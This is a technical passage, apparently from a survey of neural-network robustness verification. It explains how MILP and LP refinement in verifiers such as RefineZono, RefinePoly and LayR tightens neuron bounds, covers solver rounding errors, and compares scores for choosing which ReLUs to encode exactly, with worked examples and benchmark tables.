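| Two layers of 200 | Adversarial | 400 | 55 | 4.8 of 9 | 3.7 s |
| Small convolutional | LP-based | 4,804 | 121 | 6.6 of 9 | 3.5 s |
| Small convolutional | Adversarial | 4,804 | 546 | 3.1 of 9 | 136 s |
| Large convolutional | LP-based | 48,064 | 312 | 6.9 of 9 | 46 s |
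| One layer of 500 | Semidefinite | 500 | 298 | 0 of 9 | 312 s |

The two small convolutional networks have the same architecture, but the one with 4.5 times as many unstable neurons took almost 40 times as long. The last two networks have about equally many unstable neurons, but the smaller one took longer, partly because the verifier could not rule out any of its wrong labels from the bounds alone.

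Exact bounds take more computation for neurons in deeper layers. The program for a neuron includes every earlier layer, so in a network with nine hidden layers of 200 neurons, a neuron in layer 2 needs at most 200 binary variables and one in layer 9 may need 1,600. Precision losses also compound across layers. Deeper layers therefore tend to have more unstable neurons and looser relaxations, and the solver can discard fewer cases.

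Liao and colleagues ran a full MILP on an MNIST network with only 500 ReLUs, in five layers of 100, at ε = 0.026, with a limit of 10,000 seconds per image. It proved 40% of the images robust and took 6,100 seconds on average, although attacks had shown that up to 90% could be robust. They also tried stopping the full MILP early on a network with 16,634 ReLUs, using the output neuron furthest from a proof for one CIFAR-10 image. At every limit, up to 2,000 seconds, a program with binary variables for only a few chosen ReLUs gave a tighter bound more than ten times faster. This test covered only one neuron and one image, but it fits the general pattern that a smaller program solved almost to completion can give a tighter bound than a larger one stopped early.

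### Encoding only a window of layers

Zhao and colleagues' rolling-horizon method keeps the programs small by encoding only the last few layers before the neuron being bounded. With a window of two layers, the program for a neuron in layer 3 starts from the outputs of layer 1, and the program for a neuron in layer 4 starts from those of layer 2. The program constrains these starting outputs only by their intervals, which earlier windows have already tightened.

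This is sound because leaving out the early layers only removes constraints, so the solver searches a larger region. However, the relation between the neurons at the start of the window is lost, just as in Example B, where knowing only the separate intervals of a and b gave z ≥ −1.

They tested the method on the 85 MNIST problems from the verification competition where slope optimisation had narrowed the intervals but settled no more problems. The networks have 256 neurons per layer, and the windows cover two, three or five layers depending on the network's depth. Each program was limited to 30 seconds and two CPU threads, so a layer took at most a minute on 512 threads. A final MILP over the whole network then used these bounds. The time limit for each problem was 20 minutes in total. "Settled" in the table means the solver either proved the property or found a counterexample.

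| Source of the hidden bounds | Average interval width | Unstable neurons | Problems settled | Time for bounds | Time for final MILP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN | 96.2 | 302 | 62 | 4 s | 346 s |
| α-CROWN | 53.5 | 269 | 61 | 5 s | 341 s |
| MILP, all earlier layers | 12.9 | 102 | 79 | 121 s | 81 s |
| MILP, window | 12.4 | 102 | 80 | 90 s | 65 s |

Both MILP methods settled far more problems than bound propagation and left about a third as many unstable neurons as CROWN. If every program ran to completion, the windowed programs could not give tighter bounds than the full-depth ones. Their slightly narrower intervals must therefore come from the 30-second time limit, within which the solver gets further on smaller programs.

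The window's advantage over the full depth is mainly speed. It settled only one more problem out of 85, and the full depth gave a tighter relaxation of the final MILP, with an average minimum of −0.6 compared with −24.8 for the window. The times in the table also don't reflect a large difference in hardware. CROWN's bounds came from a single GPU, while 90 seconds on 512 threads is up to about 13 thread-hours per problem. With a small time budget, the fast methods still settled more problems.

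The length of the window matters a good deal. On one hard problem, a window of two layers stabilised no neurons in the third and fourth ReLU layers, while a window of three stabilised almost as many as the full depth. Removing the 30-second limit on the same problem stabilised hardly any more neurons, and the programs for those two layers then ran for more than four hours. The method settled this problem within five minutes, which no complete verifier in the competition had managed.

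### Rounding errors in the solver

All of this assumes that the solver's proven bound is valid. DeepPoly rounds its own bounds so that they stay sound, but this does not protect the solver's bounds. ETH Zurich describes ERAN as sound under floating-point arithmetic "with the exception of the (MI)LP solver" that two of ERAN's refinement methods use.

According to *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (Hojny, Besançon et al., 2025), virtually all available MILP solvers combine floating-point arithmetic with error tolerances, and by design cannot guarantee that accumulated rounding errors won't affect the result. These errors can make a proven lower bound slightly too high. In Example A, the property y2 − y1 > 0.5 is false because the difference is exactly 0.5 at x1 = x2 = −1. A solver that returned 0.5000001 as its proven bound would certify this false property.

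Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that false certificates can be found systematically. They attacked MIPVerify, the verifier of Tjeng and colleagues, by darkening a test image until the verifier only just certified it. They then took the allowed image on which the network came closest to an error and made tiny random changes to it until a standard PyTorch implementation mislabelled it. The errors come from the floating-point arithmetic of both the verifier and the network. At that time, they wrote, exact or conservative MILP solvers were slow, and nobody had applied them to neural networks.

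There are now better remedies for the solver's numerical errors. The simplest is a safety margin, like the one Blin and colleagues add to their approximate LP bounds. A more rigorous remedy is to recompute the bound from the solver's dual multipliers, rounding every operation down. The result is valid even if the multipliers are inaccurate, because any choice of multipliers in the dual problem gives a valid lower bound. An LP needs one such computation, but a MILP needs one for every part of the tree that the search discarded.

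SCIP 10.0, an open-source solver released in November 2025, has a new mode that solves MILPs with rational coefficients exactly, without tolerances. It can also write a certificate for both the proven bound and the best solution, which an independent program can check. Floating-point weights are rational numbers, so this mode applies to the encoding above.

Even with an exact solver, the network's own rounding errors remain. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested their effect with a certifier that computes in exact arithmetic, though it bounds how fast the network's output can change instead of solving MILPs. On three ordinary networks, a search around the test images found no false certificates at the usual radii. Murray then added a constant of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and cancelled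 it in the output layer. This changes almost nothing in exact arithmetic, and the accuracy stayed at 98.3%. But the certifier still certified 9,549 test images, and for 24 of them the search found a nearby image that the network classified differently. The risk seems small for ordinary networks, but it is real for a network from an untrusted source.

Some verifiers account for the network's rounding, but doing so limits what they can verify. Murray reports that FMIPVerify, which accounts for rounding with MILPs, has been tried only on images shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels. Another approach is to translate the network into C code and give it to a general program verifier. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), one such verifier, ESBMC, decided at most 162 of 912 benchmark problems, all correctly, and ran out of time or memory on the rest.

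ERAN's DeepPoly analysis also accounts for rounding in the network. Murray found that this did not weaken the results for networks that run in double precision. In single precision, the share of CIFAR-10 test images that DeepPoly proved both correctly classified and robust fell from 41.3% to 3.0%, even though the analysis omitted some of the rounding. On MNIST, it fell only from 97.1% to 96.7%.

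## Layer-by-layer refinement in RefineZono and RefinePoly

Computing exact bounds is practical only in the first few layers, because each preceding layer adds binary variables to a neuron's MILP. LPs remain practical for more layers. RefineZono, which Singh and colleagues built soon after DeepPoly, therefore solves MILPs in early layers and LPs in later ones, and uses a fast analysis for everything else. RefinePoly applies the same scheme to DeepPoly.

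### One pass through the network

RefineZono works through the network one layer at a time:

1. The fast analysis computes an interval [l, u] for each pre-activation in the layer.
2. For chosen neurons in the layer, a solver minimises and maximises the pre-activation over the part of the network up to that point.
3. RefineZono replaces l and u with the solver's bounds.
4. The fast analysis relaxes the layer's ReLUs using the new intervals and moves on to the next layer.

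RefineZono skips steps 2 and 3 in the first layer, where the fast analysis already gives exact intervals. After the last layer, it checks whether the remaining over-approximation contains any output that violates the property. If not, the property holds. Otherwise, RefineZono can either give up or pass the whole network and the negated property to a MILP solver. If it uses the solver, the property holds exactly when the solver proves that the constraints have no solution.

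Replacing the intervals is sound even if the solver runs out of time, because its proven bounds hold for every allowed input.

Tighter intervals shrink the ReLU relaxations in the fast analysis and tighten every later MILP and LP, so refining an early layer can make the programs for deeper layers much easier to solve.

### DeepZ as the fast analysis

RefineZono uses DeepZ as its fast analysis, which is usually less precise than DeepPoly but faster on convolutional networks. DeepZ writes each neuron as a sum such as 1 + 0.5·η1 + 0.5·η2, where η1 and η2 are unknowns between −1 and 1. All neurons share the same unknowns, so DeepZ can cancel terms when it subtracts one neuron from another. The set of values these sums allow is a zonotope.

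Weighted sums lose no precision in this form. For an unstable ReLU with input x in [l, u], DeepZ adds a new unknown η and sets

y = λx + μ + μη, where λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −ul/(2(u − l)).

As η goes from −1 to 1, y goes from λx to λ(x − l). The upper bound is the upper line of the triangle relaxation. The lower bound is a parallel line through the origin, which allows y to be negative although a ReLU's output never is. The relaxation is a parallelogram with area −l·u. DeepPoly's relaxation has area ½·(u − l)·min(u, −l), which is never larger than the parallelogram's because u − l is at most twice the larger of u and −l.

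RefineZono uses the refined bounds l and u to compute λ and μ, and leaves the pre-activation's own sum unchanged. It stores the refined interval next to the sum because cutting a zonotope at a new lower bound generally leaves a shape that is not a zonotope.

### Example C

Singh and colleagues illustrate the procedure on a network with two inputs x1 and x2, each in [0, 1]. With shorter names for the neurons, and without a final ReLU that changes nothing, it computes

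p = ReLU(x1 + x2) and q = ReLU(x1 − x2)

r = p − q + 1 and s = p − q − 1

o1 = 2·ReLU(r) + ReLU(s) + 1.25 and o2 = ReLU(r) − ReLU(s) + 1.

The property is o1 > o2. RefineZono refines r and s with MILPs and the two outputs with LPs:

| Neuron | DeepZ alone | With refinement | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | [0.5, 3] | [1, 3] | MILP |
| s | [−1.5, 1] | [−1, 1] | MILP |
| o1 | [1.65, 8.25] | [3.25, 8.25] | LP |
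| o2 | [1.5, 3.6] | [2, 3] | LP |

DeepZ alone fails because the intervals for o1 and o2 overlap. With refinement, o1 is at least 3.25 and o2 is at most 3, which proves the property. All four refined intervals are exact.

The loss of precision starts at q, whose input x1 − x2 ranges over [−1, 1]. At x1 = x2 = 0 the network computes q = 0, but the relaxation allows q = 0.5, which lowers r from 1 to 0.5. The MILP encodes this ReLU exactly and restores the bound r ≥ 1.

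That bound matters even though r was always stable. If the LPs for the outputs used only r ≥ 0.5, they would give o1 ≥ 2.25 and the intervals would still overlap. RefineZono therefore also refines provably active neurons. It skips only those whose upper bound is 0 or less, since their ReLU always outputs 0.

This property doesn't need refinement if the verifier starts from DeepPoly and bounds the difference of the outputs directly. The difference is ReLU(r) + 2·ReLU(s) + 0.25, and DeepPoly's bounds r ≥ 0.5 and ReLU(s) ≥ 0 make it at least 0.75. DeepZ gives a lower bound of −0.45 for the same difference because its relaxation allows ReLU(s) to be negative.

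### How much solving each layer gets

Three of RefineZono's parameters divide up the layers. It uses MILPs for the first k_MILP layers, LPs for the next k_LP layers, and only the fast analysis for the last k_AI layers. The fast analysis still benefits from the earlier refinement.

The other parameters limit the time within a layer. RefineZono ranks the candidate neurons by the width of their intervals and the size of their outgoing weights. The top-ranked neurons, a fraction θ of the layer, get a time limit of T per program. A further fraction δ gets a shorter limit, β times the solver's average time on the first group. If that average is 0.6 seconds and β is 0.5, each program in the second group gets 0.3 seconds.

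For fully connected MNIST networks, Singh and colleagues used MILPs in layers 2 to 4 and LPs in all later layers, with T = 1 second and β = 0.5. If layer k has p neurons, of which ω are candidates, they set

θ = ω/(5^(k−2)·p) for MILPs, θ = ω/(2^(k−5)·p) for LPs, and δ = ω/p − θ.

The last formula means that every candidate gets at least some solving time. The share that gets the full second falls with depth and starts again at the switch to LPs:

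| Layer | Program | Share of candidates with the full limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | MILP | all |
| 3 | MILP | 1/5 |
| 4 | MILP | 1/25 |
| 5 | LP | all |
| 6 | LP | 1/2 |
| 7 | LP | 1/4 |
| 8 | LP | 1/8 |

With 100 candidates and two programs for each, layer 2 can take up to 200 seconds of solving time. Layer 4 can take at most 104 seconds, but its programs have far more binary variables, so the solver will often stop before reaching their exact bounds.

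On a fully connected CIFAR-10 network, the programs have 3,072 input variables instead of 784. Singh and colleagues raised T to 6 seconds and gave the full limit to half of the candidates in layer 3 and a quarter in layer 4.

Convolutional layers have too many candidates for this, so RefineZono refines only the fully connected layers of a convolutional network. It refines every candidate in those layers, with a limit of 10 seconds per MILP on three of the networks and 15 seconds per LP on the largest one, which has 88,500 neurons. Singh and colleagues picked all these values by trying several for each network.

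### What refinement gained in 2019

For each network, Singh and colleagues took the first 100 test images and dropped any the network misclassified. They chose radii at which complete verification with RefineZono was no longer feasible. Each entry below gives the share of the remaining images that the method proved robust and its average time per image. DiffAI is a method that trains networks to be provably robust.

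| Network | Training | ε | DeepZ | DeepPoly | RefineZono |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 5×100 | DiffAI | 0.07 | 38%, 0.6 s | 53%, 0.3 s | 53%, 381 s |
| MNIST 6×100 | Normal | 0.02 | 31%, 0.6 s | 47%, 0.2 s | 67%, 194 s |
| MNIST 9×100 | Normal | 0.02 | 28%, 1.0 s | 44%, 0.3 s | 59%, 246 s |
| MNIST 6×200 | Normal | 0.015 | 13%, 1.8 s | 32%, 0.5 s | 39%, 567 s |
| MNIST 9×200 | Normal | 0.015 | 12%, 3.7 s | 30%, 0.9 s | 38%, 826 s |
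| MNIST ConvSmall | Normal | 0.12 | 7%, 1.4 s | 13%, 6.0 s | 21%, 748 s |
| MNIST ConvBig | DiffAI | 0.2 | 79%, 7 s | 78%, 61 s | 80%, 193 s |
| MNIST ConvSuper | DiffAI | 0.1 | 97%, 133 s | 97%, 400 s | 97%, 665 s |
| CIFAR-10 6×100 | Normal | 0.0012 | 31%, 4.0 s | 46%, 0.6 s | 46%, 765 s |
| CIFAR-10 ConvSmall | DiffAI | 0.03 | 17%, 5.8 s | 21%, 20 s | 21%, 550 s |

RefineZono proved robustness for more images than DeepPoly on six of the ten networks, and never for fewer. On the normally trained MNIST networks it proved 7 to 20 percentage points more, but each image took minutes instead of seconds. Each additional image proved took about 16 minutes of computation on 6×100 and almost three hours on 9×200.

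The gain shrinks as the networks get wider. It falls from 20 points on 6×100 to 7 on 6×200, while the runtime almost triples. The radius is also smaller for 6×200. On ConvBig the gain is two points, or about two images, which is too few to mean much.

On the fully connected CIFAR-10 network, refinement raised the verified share from DeepZ's 31% to 46%, but DeepPoly also reached 46%, in 0.6 seconds compared with 765 for refinement. The solver time only made up for starting from the weaker analysis. The experiment doesn't measure how much the same programs would have improved DeepPoly's bounds, though Singh and colleagues expected that combining them with DeepPoly would verify more.

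A year later, *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* reported that DeepPoly with additional single-neuron inequalities verified more images than RefineZono on the larger networks. The method took less than a minute per image on average and needed none of RefineZono's parameter tuning. RefineZono could also use those tighter relaxations in its own programs.

### Why networks trained for robustness refine faster

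With the same settings, RefineZono took 193 seconds on ConvBig and 748 on the MNIST version of ConvSmall, even though ConvBig has almost ten times as many neurons and a larger radius. ConvBig took less time because it was trained for robustness. Singh and colleagues explain that such networks have fewer candidate neurons, and that the solver finishes the programs for those candidates sooner.

Both effects follow from narrower intervals. More neurons are provably inactive and drop out of the list of candidates. More of the remaining neurons are stable, so each MILP has fewer binary variables. The three longest runtimes in the table all belong to normally trained networks.

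Other factors can outweigh the effect of training. RefineZono took 381 seconds on the DiffAI-trained 5×100 network, longer than on the normally trained 6×100 and 9×100 networks, because the radius was 3.5 times as large and a larger radius widens every interval. Refinement also helps little when a network is easy to verify. On ConvSuper, DeepZ alone proved 97% of the images robust, and refinement took an extra 532 seconds per image without proving any more.

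### Complete verification of small networks

For complete verification, RefineZono runs DeepZ once over the whole network instead of refining layer by layer. If DeepZ fails to prove the property, RefineZono passes DeepZ's intervals to a MILP solver, which decides the property exactly.

Singh and colleagues tested this mode on the 3×50 MNIST network at ε = 0.03, where DeepZ alone verified fewer than 40% of the images. They compared it with two versions of Tjeng and colleagues' approach, one that takes its initial intervals from interval arithmetic and one that takes them from LPs. Both call the MILP solver only if those bounds don't suffice.

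| Source of the intervals | Images proved robust | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| DeepZ (RefineZono) | 85% | 28 s |
| Interval arithmetic | 85% | 123 s |
| LPs | 85% | 35 s |

All three are complete, so they agree on which images are robust and differ only in time. Interval arithmetic is fast, but its loose intervals leave much more work for the MILP solver. LPs give tighter intervals but take longer than DeepZ. DeepZ's advantage over LPs is small on this network but grows with network size. On the 9×200 network, computing the intervals with LPs took more than 20 minutes before any MILP started, while a full run of the incomplete RefineZono took 14 minutes on average.

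They also verified a property of an ACAS Xu network, which has only five inputs. They split the input region into 6,300 smaller boxes and proved the property on all of them in 227 seconds, more than four times faster than the best earlier verifier. ETH Zurich's ERAN documentation now lists 9 seconds for the same property.

### How new bounds change DeepPoly's lines

RefinePoly replaces DeepZ with DeepPoly in this scheme. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020), which presents GPUPoly, a GPU version of DeepPoly, also attributes DeepPoly's precision to the tightness of these intervals.

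Suppose DeepPoly computes the interval [−2, 3] for a pre-activation x, and y = ReLU(x). The table shows the relaxation of y for this interval and for three tighter ones that a solver might return.

| Interval for x | Upper line | Lower line | Recorded lower bound of y | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [−2, 3] | 0.6x + 1.2 | x | −2 | 5 |
| [−1, 3] | 0.75x + 0.75 | x | −1 | 2 |
| [−2, 1] | 0.33x + 0.67 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
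| [0, 3] | x | x | 0 | 0 |

Refinement lowers the upper line at every point of the new interval. It changes the lower line only if it changes which of u and −l is larger. With u = 3 and l = −2, DeepPoly uses y ≥ x. When the solver lowers u to 1, y ≥ 0 gives the relaxation a smaller area, so DeepPoly switches to it.

The switch reduces the area but can make a later bound looser. Suppose a later layer computes y − x. With the old line y ≥ x, DeepPoly finds that y − x is at least 0, which is exact. With the new line y ≥ 0, it has to bound −x from below. Back-substitution replaces x by its weighted sum and continues down to the inputs without using the refined bound x ≤ 1, so the result is −3, the value that follows from DeepPoly's original upper bound on x.

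A verifier can avoid this by keeping the better of the old and new bounds. An LP does not have this problem because it contains both lower lines and can include x ≤ 1 as a constraint. The same example shows that a refined interval improves DeepPoly's later bounds only through the ReLU's lines, whereas LPs and MILPs can also use the interval directly.

### What RefinePoly combines in ERAN

ERAN's version of RefinePoly considerably extends the 2019 scheme. It starts from DeepPoly, or from GPUPoly if a GPU is available, and adds up to three kinds of refinement.

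For fully connected networks, it refines neuron by neuron, as RefineZono does, but with fewer MILPs. *PRIMA* (Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues, 2021) solves MILPs only for the second ReLU layer and LPs for later layers, because MILPs in more layers did not scale on the paper's networks. The default time limit is 1 second per program, and ETH Zurich recommends 10 seconds for the most precise results.

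RefinePoly also adds multi-neuron constraints to the network's LP. Each constraint relates the inputs and outputs of a small group of ReLUs in the same layer, usually three. RefinePoly computes these constraints with the PRIMA method. They can overcome the single-neuron barrier. For the earlier sum ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), a joint constraint can lower the bound from 3 to the true maximum of 2.

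For convolutional networks, RefinePoly can encode a limited number of neurons in the last one or two fully connected layers exactly. The final program is then a partial MILP, with binary variables for those neurons and linear constraints for all others. These layers have far fewer neurons than the convolutional ones, so a small number of binary variables covers a large part of them. ETH Zurich recommends encoding at most 100 neurons this way, with a time limit of 250 seconds.

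The settings that ETH Zurich lists for its benchmark runs vary by type of network. On the fully connected networks, RefinePoly refined individual neurons and used no exact encoding. On the convolutional networks, it did not refine individual neurons but used exact encodings, with a limit that ranged from 30 to 512 neurons. On a residual network with more than 100,000 neurons, it did neither and relied on the multi-neuron constraints.

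If RefinePoly fails to prove an image robust, ERAN searches for a counterexample. It therefore reports one of three results: verified, a misclassified image, or undecided. ERAN's option for complete verification passes DeepPoly's bounds to a MILP for the whole network, as RefineZono does with DeepZ's bounds. ETH Zurich recommends plain DeepPoly or DeepZ for this option.

Müller and colleagues renamed some of the networks. The normally trained networks called 6×100 and 9×100 in the 2019 table have only five and eight hidden layers, so later work calls them 5×100 and 8×100. The 5×100 network on which Liao and colleagues ran a full MILP is the old 6×100, at the larger radius 0.026, and not the DiffAI-trained 5×100 of the 2019 table.

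### Later uses of the scheme

Newer verifiers still spend solver time on the hidden layers first. Liao and colleagues describe a refined version of α,β-CROWN, a verifier based on branch and bound. The refined version bounds the neurons of the first layers with full MILPs, then starts branch and bound from those intervals. This refinement works only for networks of up to about 2,000 ReLUs. Liao and colleagues' own verifier first runs ordinary α,β-CROWN with a short time limit. For images that remain undecided, it bounds the hidden neurons layer by layer, as RefineZono does, with a few well-chosen binary variables in each MILP.

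Bound propagation on a GPU can also refine hidden neurons. Müller and colleagues note that β-CROWN, the branch-and-bound method behind α,β-CROWN, effectively refines the bounds of all neurons in all layers at once while it optimises the final bound. They consider this a promising addition to multi-neuron constraints, but intractable without a GPU-based solver. The LPs in RefinePoly ran on a CPU and were the main bottleneck of their verifier.

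## Choosing which neurons to refine

Layer-by-layer refinement involves choosing which neurons' bounds a solver should recompute and which ReLUs should get a binary variable in each program. RefineZono ranks neurons to make the first choice. Its MILPs give a binary variable to every unstable ReLU, and most later work on selection tries to use fewer.

### A few ReLUs bring most of the gain

In the worst case, each extra binary variable doubles a MILP's solving time, while the benefit of each further variable shrinks. Liao and colleagues measured both effects on one MNIST image and the network with five layers of 100 neurons. They bounded the neurons of layer 3 with programs that gave binary variables only to the ReLUs they had scored as most important:

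| Binary variables per program | Time | Average interval width |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.6 s | 1.76 |
| 5 | 15.7 s | 1.53 |
| 10 | 22.5 s | 1.37 |
| 20 | 42.1 s | 1.15 |
| 25 | 140 s | 1.06 |
| 29 | 373 s | 1.00 |
| up to 116 | 3,300 s | 0.90 |

Twenty binary variables gave 71% of the possible narrowing in about 1% of the time. Adding nine more made the programs almost nine times slower and narrowed the intervals by only another 0.14.

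Some unstable ReLUs don't need a binary variable when computing a given bound. Suppose a program minimises z = w1·y1 + … + wn·yn + b. If w1 is positive, minimising pushes y1 down to the larger of 0 and the ReLU's input, which is exactly the ReLU's output, so a binary variable changes nothing. Only ReLUs with negative weights need one, or positive weights if the program maximises z. Each unstable ReLU in the layer just before z therefore needs a binary variable in at most one of the two programs.

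In *SART*, Xu, Zhang and Du (2026) prove this halving and prove that no similar saving exists for ReLUs in earlier layers unless P = NP. Their encoding alone cut verification time by up to 34.4% compared with a standard MILP. The worst case depends on how evenly the weights are split between positive and negative. With 20 unstable ReLUs, one of the two programs still has 2^20 cases, about a million, if all the weights have the same sign, while the two programs have 2,048 cases in total if there are ten of each sign.

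In Example A, y1 therefore needs its binary variable for the minimum of y2 − y1, but the plain LP already returns the exact maximum, 4.5. The sign rule does not show which of the remaining ReLUs matter most, so ranking them requires some kind of score.

### RefineZono's ranking

RefineZono first drops the neurons whose upper bound is 0 or less. It orders the rest by the width of their intervals, widest first, and then again by the sum of the absolute values of their outgoing weights, largest first. It adds each neuron's two positions, and the neurons with the smallest totals get the longest time limits. Here is how that works for five neurons that each feed two neurons in the next layer:

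| Neuron | Interval | Width | Outgoing weights | Sum of absolute weights | Position by width | Position by weights | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | [−3, 3] | 6 | 0.1, −0.2 | 0.3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| B | [−1, 3] | 4 | 1, −1.5 | 2.5 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| C | [−0.5, 0.5] | 1 | 2, −2 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| D | [1, 3.5] | 2.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| E | [−5, −0.2] | dropped | | | | | |

B comes first, A and C tie, and D is last. Adding rank positions ignores how large the differences are. Multiplying width by weight would instead give 10 for B, 4 for C, 2.5 for D and 1.8 for A, which puts A last.

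The rule has two larger weaknesses. A wide interval is not necessarily loose; for example, the interval of x3 in Example A is as wide as the one in Example B but is already exact. The rule also counts all outgoing weights equally, including those to neurons that have little influence on the property.

Singh and colleagues tested the ranking on the 9×200 MNIST network by reversing it, so that the neurons ranked least important got the long time limits. The average runtime hardly changed, but the reversed version failed to verify two images that the normal version had proved robust.

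This is weak evidence that the ranking works, because it comes from one network and two images. Even if no other image changed, both changes would be losses a quarter of the time if gains and losses were equally likely. The solver also runs under time limits of a second or less, so small differences in speed can change a result. Singh and colleagues did not compare the ranking with a random order, which would be a harder test than the worst possible order.

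The experiment was also a weak test of the ranking, because every candidate in layers 2 and 5 gets the full time limit and low-ranked candidates in other layers still get a shorter one. Refinement verified 26 percentage points more images than DeepZ on this network, and most of that gain remained when the ranking was reversed. The ranking may be good but used where order hardly matters, or it may be barely better than chance.

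### Partial MILP

A partial MILP gives a binary variable to each unstable ReLU in a chosen set X and keeps the triangle relaxation for the others. Liao and colleagues use "opening" a ReLU to mean giving it a binary variable. The program is the LP when X is empty and the full MILP when X contains every unstable ReLU.

Any choice of X is sound because treating more ReLUs exactly can only remove solutions from the program, as a lemma in *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) states. Adding neurons to X therefore never loosens the bound, and a property proved with a small X also holds for the full encoding. A poor choice of X can still make verification slower or less precise.

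Liao and colleagues work layer by layer, as RefineZono does. For each neuron they bound, they choose K earlier ReLUs to treat exactly. For a network with N neurons, this takes at most about 2N·2^K LPs, compared with up to 2^N for a single program that treats every ReLU exactly. The number of LPs grows exponentially only with K, which the user sets.

Choosing X is difficult because opening one ReLU may tighten the bound only if others are opened too. The earlier sum ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2) has an LP upper bound of 3 and a true maximum of 2. Opening only the first ReLU leaves the bound at 3, because at x1 = x2 = 1 the first outputs 2 and the triangle relaxation allows the second to output 1 on input 0. Opening only the second also leaves it at 3, reached at x1 = 1 and x2 = −1. Opening both lowers it to 2. There are about 10^27 ways to pick 20 ReLUs out of 200, so testing every set is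 infeasible. The methods below instead score each ReLU separately and open those with the highest scores.

### Divide and Slide

*Divide and Slide* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2020) refines a network's relaxation piece by piece with LayR, a tool that handles sigmoid and tanh as well as ReLU. LayR starts by enclosing each neuron's activation function in one polygon, which for a ReLU is the triangle. To refine a neuron, it cuts the neuron's input interval into one more piece, encloses the function on each piece in its own polygon, and uses integer variables to select the piece. This encoding is exact for a ReLU cut at 0. It is never exact for a sigmoid, but the error shrinks towards zero as the number of pieces grows.

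LayR passes through the network several times. In each layer, it refines a fixed percentage of neurons and recomputes their intervals with MILPs that cover only the last two or three layers, much like the rolling-horizon method. It ranks the neurons by

(u − l)/Ω · w,

where Ω is the number of pieces a neuron already has and w is its weight in the next layer. In convolutional layers it leaves out w. Dividing by Ω moves a neuron down the list once LayR has refined it.

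Huang and colleagues measured how much this narrowed the range of the correct label's score, starting from bounds computed by ERAN. On a sigmoid network with 500 neurons, the range shrank by 26% to 55% on four images, taking about 16 minutes per image. On the largest network, with about 87,000 neurons, it shrank by only 2% to 4% in two to three hours. A narrower range does not always lead to a proof, and they did not report how many more properties the method verified.

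They also had doubts about their ranking. On one convolutional network, later passes added integer variables but took no longer than the first and did not shrink the range further. They suspected Gurobi was removing most of the new variables before the search began, which would mean the ranking had not picked the most important neurons. They said better neuron selection would make the method faster.

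Liao and colleagues set out to improve on LayR, the method Huang and colleagues introduced in *Divide and Slide*, but their comparison covers only part of it. In the comparison, they score a ReLU by |w|·(u − l), where w is its weight into the neuron being bounded, and use integer variables only for ReLUs in the layer directly before that neuron. LayR refines neurons in every layer, so a window of several layers could contain several layers of integer variables. The comparison therefore tests only the ranking formula, and LayR as a whole might do better or worse.

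### Global scores from branching rules

Branch-and-bound verifiers face a similar problem when they choose the next ReLU to split into its two cases. Liao and colleagues adapted two of these verifiers' rules, BaB-SR and FSB, into scores for partial MILP. They call these scores global because they do not depend on any particular solution of the program.

Suppose the goal is an upper bound on a neuron z. The score first estimates how strongly each ReLU influences z. For a ReLU b in the layer just before z, the estimate λ(b) is its weight into z, written w_bz. For a ReLU a one layer earlier, it is

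λ(a) = Σ_b w_ab · r(b) · λ(b), with r(b) = u/(u − l),

where the sum runs over the ReLUs b that a feeds, and l and u are the bounds of b. The factor r(b) is the slope of the triangle's upper line. It is 1 for a neuron that is always active and 0 for one that is always inactive. The score of a ReLU with bias β, the constant in its weighted sum, is then

| r·l·max(λ, 0) + m − r·λ·β |,

where m is max(0, λβ) in BaB-SR and min(0, λβ) in FSB. Without biases, both versions reduce to −r·l·max(λ, 0). The factor −r·l equals −ul/(u − l), the height of the upper line at x = 0, which is the largest error the triangle can make. The score is thus the worst possible error at the ReLU times its estimated effect on z. It is zero when λ is negative, which agrees with the sign rule.

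Shmuel and Katz also reuse a branching rule to choose two or three neurons from one layer for multi-neuron constraints. They score each neuron using an estimate of how wide the output's range would remain if that neuron's case were settled. They then pick the layer with the highest total score and the top neurons in it. With this method, the Marabou verifier solved 301 of 344 robustness problems on MNIST networks, most of which used activation functions other than ReLU. Marabou with DeepPoly alone solved 202. A version that built such constraints for nearly all unstable neurons solved only 94, because it ran out of time on most of the others.

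Refining all the neurons worked better on one of the six networks, where it solved all 36 problems and the selective version solved 29. The experiment shows that refining a small selection of neurons can beat refining all of them, but it does not compare the branching rule with a simpler way of choosing the same number.

### The solution-aware score

The triangle relaxation's error at a ReLU depends on the LP solution. The error can be large when the ReLU's input x is 0, but it is zero when x equals its lower bound l or upper bound u. Liao and colleagues therefore solve one LP for the bound they want, with no ReLUs encoded exactly, and score each ReLU by its error at that solution. This LP takes little time compared with the partial MILP that follows.

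Write x* and y* for the values the LP gives to a ReLU's input and output when it maximises z. For a ReLU b in the layer just before z, the solution-aware score is

score(b) = w_bz · (y_b* − max(0, x_b*)).

This is how much z would fall if b output its correct value and nothing else changed.

Example D adds two ReLUs to those of Example A. The inputs x1 and x2 range over [−1, 1], and the ReLUs are

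y1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), y2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 + 2.5), y3 = ReLU(x1 + x2), y4 = ReLU(x2).

The property is that z = y1 − y2 − 3·y3 + 2·y4 is always negative. The LP finds a maximum of 0.5 at x1 = x2 = −1, so it cannot prove this. There the LP sets y1 to 1, although the correct output is 0, and it gives the other three ReLUs their correct outputs. ReLU y2 is stable, which leaves three candidates to open:

| ReLU | Interval of its input | Weight in z | Width × absolute weight | Global score | Solution-aware score | Actual fall in the bound if opened |
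|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y1 | [−2, 2] | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| y3 | [−2, 2] | −3 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| y4 | [−1, 1] | 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

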